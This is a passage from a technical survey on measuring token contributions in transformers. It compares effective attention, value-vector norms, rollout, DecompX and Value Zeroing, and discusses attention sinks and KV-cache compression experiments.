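GlobEnc correlates well with gradients but scores below integrated gradients in all three columns, which is a reason not to treat agreement with gradients as proof of faithfulness. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ALTI's Euclidean version scored 0.300 and plain norms scored 0.134. That comparison overstates ALTI's advantage, because those norms include only the first normalization, the combination that scored so poorly in the GlobEnc table.

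Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, perhaps because Manhattan length is less sensitive to extreme entries.

### The feed-forward layer and DecompX

The feed-forward layer can't bring new tokens into the mixture at a position, but it can strengthen one token's contribution and weaken another's. To include this layer, we have to divide the output of a nonlinear function $g$ among contributions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ that the model summed before applying $g$.

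Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, use integrated gradients for this step. With a starting point of zero, and with $S = \sum_j u_j$, the share of $u_j$ in one entry of the vector is

$$u_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\,dt = u_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S},$$

since $g(0) = 0$. *DecompX* describes its method differently, as replacing $g$ with a straight line through the origin and the point $(S, g(S))$. The slope of that line is $g(S)/S$, so the two methods divide the output in the same way, apart from how they handle biases.

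The shares add up to the true output, but they can miss the effect of a token that suppresses it. Suppose $g$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and two tokens contribute 2 and −3. The sum is −1, so the output is 0 and both tokens get a share of 0, even though the output would be 2 without the second token.

#### What the feed-forward layer changes

Kobayashi and colleagues drew attention maps before and after each component and measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. The feed-forward step changed the map by an average of 0.21 across layers in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. It tended to amplify particular kinds of pairs, such as fragments of one word or words in a fixed expression.

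Much of this change then disappeared. In most layers, the vector on the residual path was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output, and the next normalization shrank the few entries through which the feed-forward layer had its effect. Ignoring the 1% of entries that the normalization shrinks most reduced the change to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. Leaving out the feed-forward layer is therefore a smaller mistake than leaving out the residual path, at least for a map of contribution lengths. The layer may also change a contribution's direction without changing its length much, which such a map would not show.

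#### Carrying vectors instead of scores

Rollout reduces each contribution to one number before moving to the next layer. Suppose a word reaches a position by two paths, one adding a vector $v$ and the other adding $-v$. Rollout adds two positive scores, although the word's total contribution is zero.

*DecompX* avoids this by keeping a separate vector for each input word at every position, so that $x_i^l = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}^l$, where $x_{i \Leftarrow k}^l$ is the part that comes from word $k$. The attention step combines these parts with the model's own weights:

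$$\sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, x_{j \Leftarrow k}^l\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}.$$

The parts then go through the residual paths, normalizations and feed-forward layer, and finally the classifier. Each bias is split among the words according to how well their vectors align with it. Each word gets one signed number per label, and these numbers add up to the model's score for that label. Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the last hidden vector, so they give the same explanation for every label.

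*DecompX* tests its method by replacing the highest-scoring tokens in BERT's input with [MASK] and measuring the average fall in the predicted label's probability.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward layer | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
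| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX leads by a wide margin on every task. ALTI no longer beats integrated gradients on every task, so its earlier lead depended partly on the datasets or on deleting tokens instead of masking them. The test favors DecompX, because it measures the probability of one label and DecompX is the only attention-based method in the table that takes the label into account. Leaving out the classifier reduced DecompX's score more than leaving out the feed-forward layer or the biases did. But carrying vectors also helps by itself, since a version without the classifier, feed-forward layer or biases still did better than GlobEnc.

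DecompX treats the attention weights and the normalization's standard deviations from the original run as constants. Like standard attention for a single head, it accounts for what each word supplied but not for how the word influenced the attention weights.

### Rollout in recent work

Rollout with the residual share fixed at 0.5 is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer, whose tokens are image patches, and chooses it as the most direct readout of how the model routes information to [CLS]. Unlike the attention matrices, the 0.5 does not come from the model, and the BERT results suggest that it can change which patches rank highest. The vision model's residual share could be quite different from BERT's, so someone would have to measure it.

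*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies transformers that predict a single number, uses "influence" and "information flow" to describe only what rollout's multiplied matrices contain, not how the hidden vectors evolve.

In decoder-only models, rollout also builds up weight on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If every later token gives it an attention weight of 0.3 in each of 32 layers, and rollout assigns a fixed half of each layer's weight to the residual path, over 99% of a late token's score ends up on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema expected this kind of bias and recommended adjusting for how many tokens each position can read from.

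*AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in a test of rollout on generative models. Rollout concentrated large scores on the last two patches of each image, possibly because of the causal mask. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the AtMan method, which changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output.

### Chaining effective attention

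Abnar and Zuidema suggested building rollout from effective attention as a next step, but didn't try it. Effective attention matrices can be multiplied across layers, but the result is hard to defend.

In the earlier example, a head with values 1 and −1 had weights (0.8, 0.2) and effective weights (0.3, −0.3). Suppose these are token 1's weights in the second layer, and that each token attended equally to both tokens in the first layer. With the fixed half for the residual path, the first layer's rows are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

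| | Standard attention | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer row with fixed half | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.65, −0.15) |
| After multiplying by the first layer | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.05) |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.90, 0.10) |

Word 2's share falls from 30% to 10%, although both rows give the same head output. The rescaling is also unstable, because rows with negative entries can sum to nearly zero. Setting the negative entries to zero would avoid negative scores, but the weights would no longer reproduce the head's output. Efficient attention fixes the row sums but can still contain negative entries.

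The null component cancels when we multiply it by the head's value vectors, but rollout multiplies it by the previous layer's attention matrix, where it need not cancel. This is a bigger difficulty than the signs, since DecompX handles signed contributions without trouble.

Effective attention can still give the wrong contributions when a method tracks vectors as well as weights. Suppose the value 1 at position 1 consists of 0.8 from word 1 and 0.2 from word 2, while the value −1 at position 2 consists of 0.1 from word 1 and −1.1 from word 2. With the standard weights, word 1 contributes $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ and word 2 contributes $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 1.1 = -0.06$. With the effective weights, the contributions are 0.21 and 0.39. Both pairs add up to the head's output of 0.6, but the model applied only the standard weights to each word's part. A method that traces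 words through several layers should therefore use standard attention, together with the vectors it multiplies.

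## Attention sinks and long inputs in decoder-only models

The published comparisons of standard and effective attention in BERT use inputs of at most 128 tokens. Current decoder-only models process thousands of tokens, and many of their heads put most of their attention weight on the first one. On long inputs, effective attention is spread over so many tokens that it shows little about which ones a head took information from. The first token usually has a value vector with a small norm, so the two measures differ more on that token than on any other.

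### The null space in long inputs

The null space takes up at least $(n - d_v)/n$ of the dimensions of a row of attention weights. After the projection, a token keeps on average the remaining fraction, at most $d_v/n$, of its own standard weight.

| Head dimension | Tokens | Null space, minimum share | Own weight kept, maximum average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (BERT-base) | 128 | 50% | 50% |
| 64 (BERT-base) | 512 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
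| 128 | 8,192 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 128 | 131,072 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In a decoder-only model, each row of the attention matrix needs its own projection, so $n$ is the number of tokens that row can attend to. The table therefore describes the last row of a text. If a layer limits attention to a window of recent tokens, $n$ is at most the length of the window.

A null space with 98.4% of the dimensions doesn't remove 98.4% of every row. The effect depends on the row, and the simplest case is a head that puts all its weight on token $j$. That token's effective weight is then

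$$a^{\perp}_j = v_j\,(V^\top V)^{+}\,v_j^\top,$$

which is the $j$th diagonal entry of the projection matrix $U_rU_r^\top$. For a typical token among 8,192, with a head dimension of 128, it is about 0.016. The other 8,191 entries have a root-mean-square size of about 0.0014, so token $j$ still stands out by a factor of about 11. This factor is roughly $\sqrt{d_v}$ and doesn't shrink as the text gets longer.

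The ranking is less reliable when a head spreads its attention over several tokens. If it attends equally to ten tokens, and the value vectors point in unrelated directions, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{128/10}$, or 3.6. The largest of several thousand random entries is typically about 3.8 times their root mean square, so some tokens with almost no standard attention will outrank some of the ten.

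#### Tokens that keep their weight

Statisticians call this diagonal entry the leverage of an observation and use it to find unusual data points in a regression. Here, tokens with unusual value vectors have high leverage. A token whose value vector is not a linear combination of the others has a leverage of 1 and keeps all its attention weight, however long the text is.

The share of a token's weight that effective attention keeps also depends on the length of the token's value vector. Among 8,192 value vectors in random directions, it keeps 1.6% of the weight for a vector of ordinary length, about 61% for one ten times as long, and only 0.016% for one a tenth as long. Real value vectors differ this much. *KVCompose* (2025), a paper on compressing the stored keys and values of language models, reports that the lengths of value vectors vary by a factor of nearly 100.

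In a long text, effective attention gives more weight to tokens whose value vectors are long or unusual. Common words that recur throughout the text probably lose most of their weight, because their value vectors are likely to be similar.

### Attention sinks

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for tokens that attract a lot of attention without being relevant to the text. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao, Tian and colleagues found that heads beyond the first two layers attend heavily to the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds that a sink must also contribute little. BERT's [SEP] fits this definition.

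Estimates of how common sinks are depend on the threshold. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeds 0.3. On inputs of 64 tokens, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B met this condition. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. (Their introduction describes the last figure as a share of the attention, but their table counts heads.)

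Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's hidden vector has a very large norm, but its keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The first token gets a large attention weight because its key forms a small angle with most queries.

If a sink's value vector were exactly zero, its norm and its effective weight would both be zero. If the value vector is short but nonzero, the effective weight depends heavily on the length of the prompt. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector a tenth as long as usual, in a head of dimension 128. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the value vectors are normally linearly independent, so the sink's effective weight is also 0.8. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it would be roughly 0.001, even though the sink's standard weight and value vector are the same in both prompts. The sink's norm is small in both.

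Some methods keep standard attention and correct for sinks by hand. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better, and use its attention to set how much each token counts in training. In one Llama-3-8B model, the first token of a response received 12.6% of the weight and the second received 3.4%. They reset the first token's weight to the average for the response, because the opening words usually mattered little.

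#### Why models form them

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. The weights in each row must sum to 1, so a head has to assign weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for that weight because every later token can attend to it.

Gu and colleagues tested this idea by training small language models with an extra learned key in each head, paired with a value vector fixed at zero. In the ordinary model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, and 73% had a sink on the extra key instead. The two models predicted held-out text about equally well (a loss of 3.72 with the extra key and 3.73 without it). Heads evidently benefit from having somewhere to put spare attention weight, even if it supplies no information.

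When the fixed value vector's length was set to 20 instead of zero, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and 26% had one on the first token again. This is good evidence that a sink is useful partly because its value vector is short, though the evidence comes only from models of about 60 million parameters.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing tokens too thoroughly, which would make the tokens' hidden vectors hard to tell apart. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they left out the special token that starts every input. This result is hard to interpret because a model that relies on a start token may behave oddly without one.

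Their training experiment avoids this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths.

They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head changes the hidden vector substantially when it attends to the apostrophe and barely changes it when it attends to the start token. The second case resembles the "no-op" that Clark and colleagues proposed for BERT.

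These explanations are compatible, since a head that adds little also mixes little. Whether sinks are empty is less settled. *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, cites an analysis arguing that the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. Norms could understate such a contribution, because even a short vector can matter if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

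### What deleting a token does

A sink may add almost nothing to a head's output and still be the token whose deletion changes that output most. Suppose we delete token $j$ and leave the query and all the other keys unchanged. The softmax divides each remaining weight by $1 - \alpha_j$, so the new output is

$$z' = \frac{z - \alpha_j v_j}{1 - \alpha_j},$$

and the output moves by

$$z' - z = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(z - v_j).$$

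*CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula and uses it to choose which tokens to delete. As derived earlier, the length of $\alpha_j(v_j - z)$ is the output's sensitivity to the token's score. Deleting the token changes the output by that length divided by $1 - \alpha_j$. The division makes little difference for a weight of 0.01 but multiplies the length by 5 for a weight of 0.8.

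The table applies the formula to the row from the earlier comparison of norms with effective attention. The value vectors are (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output is (0.18, 0.10).

| Token | Standard attention | Effective attention | Norm | Shift after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Token 1 behaves like a sink. It ranks last by both effective attention and the norm, but deleting it moves the output more than five times as far as deleting token 2. After token 1 is deleted, tokens 2 and 3 get a weight of 0.5 each, and the output becomes (0.5, 0.5), which is more than three times as long as before.

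If the sink's value vector is zero, deleting the sink and renormalizing the remaining weights multiplies the output by $1/(1 - \alpha_j)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the sink's attention weight. For a weight of 0.8, the output vector becomes 5 times as long, and for a weight of 0.99, 100 times. A head that was nearly inactive for this token then makes a full-sized contribution that the later layers were not trained on.

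#### Dropping the first tokens during generation

A decoder-only model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size but discards the attention sink.

Xiao and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better:

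| Tokens kept in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

Removing the first four tokens can make a working model useless, even though their content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues explain that removing the first tokens removes much of the softmax's denominator. The deletion formula implies that heads with most of their weight on a sink then produce much larger outputs than usual.

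The damage from dropping the first tokens varies between models. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B. The formula gives the change in one head's output, so it can't predict how much that change will affect the rest of the model.

Leaving the start token out of the input is a different change, because the model then computes every key and value without it. Barbero and colleagues trained one small model with a start token always first. Without that token, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 and the sink disappeared. In a model trained without a fixed start token, the loss was about 2.7 with or without one, since whichever token came first became the sink. The recent tokens in Xiao and colleagues' cache can't become the sink this way, because the model computed their keys when they weren't first.

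### Evidence from compressing the cache

Many methods save memory by scoring the tokens in the cache and discarding those with the lowest scores. This offers a practical way to test measures of token use, since discarding the tokens that a better measure scores lowest should harm the model's output less. But the test only shows the effect of deleting tokens, so a measure can do badly on it and still describe well what each token supplied.

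Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, took the weight-based token scores of two existing methods, H2O and Scissorhands, and multiplied them by the length of each token's value vector. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received, while Scissorhands adds up only the recent attention. The researchers kept half the cache and tested two 7-billion-parameter models on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, such as question answering and summarization. The table shows the models' average scores over the 16 tasks.

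| Model | Base method | Weight only | Weight × value length | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | H2O | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | Scissorhands | 29.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |

Including the value vectors recovered between about half and three quarters of what compression lost, and helped on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks. But the sinks' value vectors were close to zero, so the combined score would have discarded the sinks. Guo and colleagues therefore had to make an exception and always keep the first few tokens, whatever their scores. The improvement is evidence for using value-vector norms to rank ordinary tokens, but the exception confirms that these norms don't predict what happens when a sink is removed.

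Later results are less consistent. *SelKV* (2026) follows Guo and colleagues in calling attention weight an incomplete proxy for importance. *KVCompose* tried multiplying its attention scores by the lengths of the value vectors. This helped Qwen models modestly in some settings but gave clearly worse results for Llama-3.1 8B, so the final method uses attention weights alone. Llama may have done worse because the multiplication lowered the sinks' scores and caused the method to discard them, but the paper doesn't test this.

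#### Scoring by the effect of deletion

Goel and colleagues instead score each token by the deletion formula. They added it to three methods in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Among these, TOVA uses the weights in the latest token's row, and SnapKV uses those from the end of the prompt. The table shows the average LongBench score for the original method before the arrow and the score with the deletion formula after it. The model scored 49.2 with the full cache.

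| Base method | 2,048 tokens kept | 4,096 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | 16.9 → 33.3 | 26.4 → 40.4 |
| TOVA | 37.5 → 38.2 | 41.5 → 42.2 |
| SnapKV | 39.6 → 40.1 | 45.2 → 45.3 |

The large gains for H2O are probably not typical, and the gains of less than one point for the other two methods are a better guide. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) tested H2O on the same model and benchmark and got 42.0 with only about 139 tokens per head. Go and Park compressed the cache once, after the model had read the whole prompt, whereas Goel and colleagues discarded tokens while the model was still reading. H2O seems to do very badly in that second setting, which left more room for improvement.

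The gains may be small because, when no weight is close to 1, the formula is nearly the weight times the distance between the value vector and the output. If most value vectors are about equally far from the output, the ranking hardly changes. The exact formula may not matter much either. Goel and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, replacing the head's output with the plain average of the value vectors, and with 2,048 tokens it did slightly better for H2O (34.1) and SnapKV (40.7).

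The formula also covers only one deletion at a time. Deleting a set of tokens with total weight $A$ and weighted average value $\bar v$ moves the output by $\frac{A}{1-A}(z - \bar v)$. This change can be small even when each token's own score is large, because the tokens' value vectors may average to something close to the output. In tests on a smaller Llama model, Goel and colleagues found that their method worked better when it discarded fewer tokens at once.

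Go and Park include the output projection in the formula so that it measures the change in what the head adds to the residual path. Sinks tend to rank high because of their large weights, so the method needs no special rule to protect them.

Another comparison was between HeadKV, which gives some heads more memory than others, and a version that adjusts HeadKV's selections according to how much the output would change. The scores below include results on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts.

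| Model and test | Cache kept | HeadKV | HeadKV with output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER | 10% | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | 1.5% | 47.3 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B, RULER | 10% | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| Mistral-7B, LongBench | 1.5% | 38.8 | 39.1 |

Taking the output into account helped in all four comparisons, but only once by more than a point.

Which attention row is read can matter more than which measure is used. Go and Park take their scores from the first meaningful token the model generates, skipping punctuation and other formatting, rather than from the prompt. With 10% of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.9 on RULER using this method. Taking the token scores from the prompt lowered the result by only 0.6 points, but taking the head scores from the prompt as well lowered it by 11.2 points in total. The heads that are active while the model reads a prompt are often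 not the ones it relies on when it answers.

#### Refreshing tokens instead of deleting them

Scoring tokens by attention weight times value norm suits a task that leaves every token in place. *CONDUIT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reuses the cached keys and values of images after the text before them changes, although the change makes those vectors slightly wrong. It multiplies each image token's attention weight by the length of its value vector, adjusts for how relevant the image is, and recomputes only the 10% of image tokens with the highest scores. The other tokens stay in the cache, so no sink disappears.

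Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58.7 across five datasets with this method, compared with 57.1 with the next-best selective method, 51.0 when it reused everything, and 60.5 when it recomputed everything. Weighting by attention is justified here because the weights measure how much a head's output changes when its value vectors change. The length of a value vector only roughly indicates the size of the error, which can't be known without recomputing the token.

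#### Where effective attention would stand

None of these cache studies ranks tokens by effective attention. The calculations above suggest that such a ranking would be a poor guide to which tokens to delete, because effective attention gives sinks almost no weight in long texts. Exempting the first tokens from deletion would solve that problem, as it did for norms. But effective attention would also spread the weight on ordinary tokens over thousands of others, which norms don't do. Repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment with effective weights in place of standard ones would be a simple way to check this.

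### Models with fewer sinks

Developers can also change the architecture so that heads need a sink less. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without making each row sum to 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

This change also simplifies the choice of measure. Each weight depends only on its own score, so deleting a token leaves the other weights unchanged and changes the output by exactly $\alpha_j v_j$. For a single head, the norm of $\alpha_j v_j$ therefore measures the effect of deleting the token as well as that of setting its value vector to zero. However, a bias shared by all the value vectors no longer adds a constant to the output, because the row sums vary. The bias should therefore be included in each token's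 norm, and there is no longer a reason to force the rows of effective attention to sum to 1. The minimum size of the null space stays the same.

Another approach is gated attention, which scales the attention output by a gate computed from the input. According to Su and colleagues, gating reduces sinks, improves performance and limits the accuracy lost when a model's numbers are stored at lower precision. A gate can shut a head off directly, so the head doesn't have to put its attention weight on a token with a short value vector.

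Attention plots of a gated model need more care for the same reason. If a gate multiplies a head's output by 0.01, the head can have 90% of its weight on one word and still add almost nothing. In a model with sinks, readers can often recognize an inactive head by its large weight on the first token, but a gated head can be inactive with any pattern of weights.

Effective attention doesn't reveal the gate's effect either. Multiplying the output by a nonzero gate doesn't change which combinations of value vectors cancel, so the null space and the effective weights stay the same. Norms account for the gate if the calculation applies it to each value vector before the output projection.

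## Testing a measure by changing the model's computation

The formulas for a single head show what each measure calculates, but not whether a token with a high score affected the output of a trained model with many heads and layers. To test that, researchers change something about a token, run the rest of the model, and check whether the effects match the scores.

A test of this kind has four steps:

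1. Choose the output to explain, such as one head's output, a token's vector after a whole layer, or the probability of the model's answer.
2. Choose the intervention.
3. Run the unaltered model once and score every token with each measure, adding random scores as a baseline.
4. Apply the intervention and compare its effects with the scores. The comparison can be a rank correlation over all tokens, or the fall in the answer's probability after removing the top few.

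### What each intervention favours

The choice of intervention can decide the result of the test in advance. The table shows how far a head's output moves under five interventions, and which measure predicts each movement exactly. The head is the one from the comparison of norms with effective attention, which has weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and value vectors (0.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Intervention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Exact measure |
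|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector of length 1 to the token's value vector | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Standard attention |
| Set the value vector to zero | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Norm |
| Replace the value vector with the average of all three | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Weight × distance from the average |
| Erase the weight and renormalize the rest | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Deletion formula |
| Add a vector of length 1, spread over tokens by the projection matrix | 0.018 | 0.178 | 0.100 | Effective attention |

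The last intervention is the one that suits effective attention, but nobody seems to have used it. If $P = U_rU_r^\top$ is the projection matrix, the intervention adds $P_{mj}\,\delta$ to the value vector of every token $m$, so the output moves by $\sum_m a_m P_{mj}\,\delta = a^{\perp}_j\,\delta$. If token $j$ is one of two duplicates, each of the two gets half of $\delta$. A test that alters one token at a time will therefore tend to count against effective attention.

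Blocking an attention link sets one score to minus infinity, which for the receiving token is the same as erasing the weight and renormalizing. Removing or replacing an input token changes more of the computation, because it also changes the token's key and everything that later layers compute from it. None of the measures in the table exactly predicts the effect of removing or replacing a token. This test comes closest to showing whether a token made a difference, but it doesn't show which part of the model was responsible.

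### Unfamiliar states and redundant tokens

An intervention can put the model in a state that it never encountered in training, which may cause some of the damage. Vashishth and colleagues found that on IMDB, equal attention weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the model had trained with them, but by 6.3 points when they were imposed on a model that had trained normally. The larger drop includes both the loss of useful weights and the effect of an average that the model had not trained with.

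One precaution is to repeat the test with a milder replacement. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced every head's attention patterns with equal weights, then with that head's average pattern over the dataset. Both replacements gave the same result, so the effect probably didn't depend on how unusual the replacement was.

Redundant tokens cause the opposite error, as redundant parts of a model do. If a prompt contains the same fact twice, removing either copy may not change the output. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt, together with an unrelated distractor. They scored the original value and the distractor by how much removing each one lowered the output's probability. Before the extra copies were added, this score distinguished the value from the distractor with an AUROC of 93 to 97 on four models (50 is chance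 and 100 is perfect). With the copies, the AUROC fell to between 54 and 69.

Confident predictions hide effects in a similar way. Xu and colleagues prove that if the model gives its answer a probability of at least $m$ both with and without a token, removing the token changes the log-probability by at most $(1-m)/m$. For $m = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.01.

Removing tokens in groups and trying several replacement values both help with redundancy. Xu and colleagues found 84 cases in which one replacement left the output unchanged but another changed it.

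### Erasing weights in text classifiers

Serrano and Smith tested standard attention by setting some weights in a classifier's last attention layer to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and rerunning only the final classification step. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk toward zero in a way that never occurred in training. The four datasets contained product reviews, restaurant reviews, film reviews, and questions sorted by topic, and each had five or ten possible labels.

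They first erased single attention weights. Erasing the largest weight in a text almost always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But in their hierarchical recurrent models, neither erasure changed the predicted label in roughly 84–90% of texts. This surprised them because those models usually attend over ten or fewer sentences.

They then erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the label changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. Besides ranking the weights by attention and at random, they ranked them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by that gradient times the weight.

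The 16 models with an encoder combined two attention layouts, two encoder types and four datasets. In each model, the gradient ranking changed the label sooner than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. The attention ranking still tended to change the label sooner than a random order did. In models without an encoder, where each vector depends on one word, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

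The gradient ranking has an advantage in this test because the gradient for a weight depends on the token's value vector, as shown earlier for BERT. It can therefore show whether a word counts for or against the predicted label, which a weight can't. This advantage doesn't come from describing attention better, so the test is good evidence against using weights alone to explain a classification, but weaker evidence about whether weights describe what information the attention layer took from the tokens.

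Labels changed after far fewer erasures in models whose encoder combined each word only with its near neighbours than in models with a recurrent encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a label over many positions. They did not test transformers or norms.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the erasure test and found another reason the label is slow to change. Ordinary LSTM classifiers again needed many erasures, but the label changed much sooner in LSTMs trained to make the hidden vectors within a text more different from one another. If the vectors are nearly alike, moving weight between them hardly changes their average, however well the weights describe what the layer read.

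### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, which uses an intervention as the measure itself. To score token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ in one layer, it sets $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, recomputes $i$'s vector at the end of the layer, and measures the cosine distance from the original:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right).$$

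Value Zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same. Norm-based measures cover the computation only up to the attention output, while Value Zeroing also covers the residual paths, normalizations and feed-forward layer. It requires no assumption about how to divide a nonlinear function's output among tokens, but the calculation must be repeated for each token.

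The paper argues against deleting the input token because deletion changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe how the model mixed tokens in the original run, but a test of what difference the token made should include its effect on the weights.

#### Finding the cue word

The main test used the agreement sentences described earlier, each with one known cue word. The 4,276 sentences came from five datasets, with half used for training and half for testing. For each layer, the researchers took the scores in the hidden word's row and calculated the cue's share of the total and its rank.

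Across the layers of BERT, Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other measures of context mixing, including norms, which had done much better than standard attention. GlobEnc and ALTI did poorly when used one layer at a time, without rollout.

Part of this gap arises because each row of scores includes the [MASK] symbol that replaces the hidden word. Each row sums to 1, so a measure that counts the residual path gives much of the total to [MASK] and leaves less for the cue. If [MASK] ranks first and the cue second, a single-token cue gets an average precision of 0.5 instead of 1. Value Zeroing never removes the residual path, so it doesn't have this disadvantage. Leaving [MASK] out of every row would make the comparison fairer.

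#### Probing and input replacement

Two further tests don't depend on people's expectations about which tokens should score high. In the first, a probing test, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the [MASK] vector at each layer whether the answer was singular or plural. They then checked whether the cue scored higher in layers where the answer's number was easier to predict. In the second, they replaced each input token with an "unknown" symbol and compared the resulting drop in the correct form's probability with the token's score, combined over all layers by rollout.

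The table gives the rank correlations for BERT, with the pretrained model before the slash and the model trained on agreement after it.

| Measure | With probing, by layer | With input replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Standard attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms, residual path and normalization | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
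| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The probing result is less informative than it looks. BERT-base has 12 layers, so each correlation rests on 12 points, and the gap between norms and Value Zeroing could easily be chance. The probe also measures how much information has accumulated by a given layer, while the scores measure what that layer added. The probe improves steadily with depth, so any score that rises with depth will correlate well with it. Gradient scores, which fall with depth, had correlations as low as −1.00. The sharp improvements in probing at layers 4 and 9 of the model trained on agreement are better evidence, because Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight at those same layers.

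The replacement test is more convincing because it changes the input, which none of these measures does. The correlations are all low, perhaps partly because only the cue matters in these sentences, so the ranking of the other words is mostly noise. Comparing only how often each measure ranks the cue first would avoid this problem.

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied Value Zeroing to texts with several cue words. Since the method zeroes one token at a time, it can understate each cue's importance when any one of them is enough on its own.

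### Learning which heads to trust

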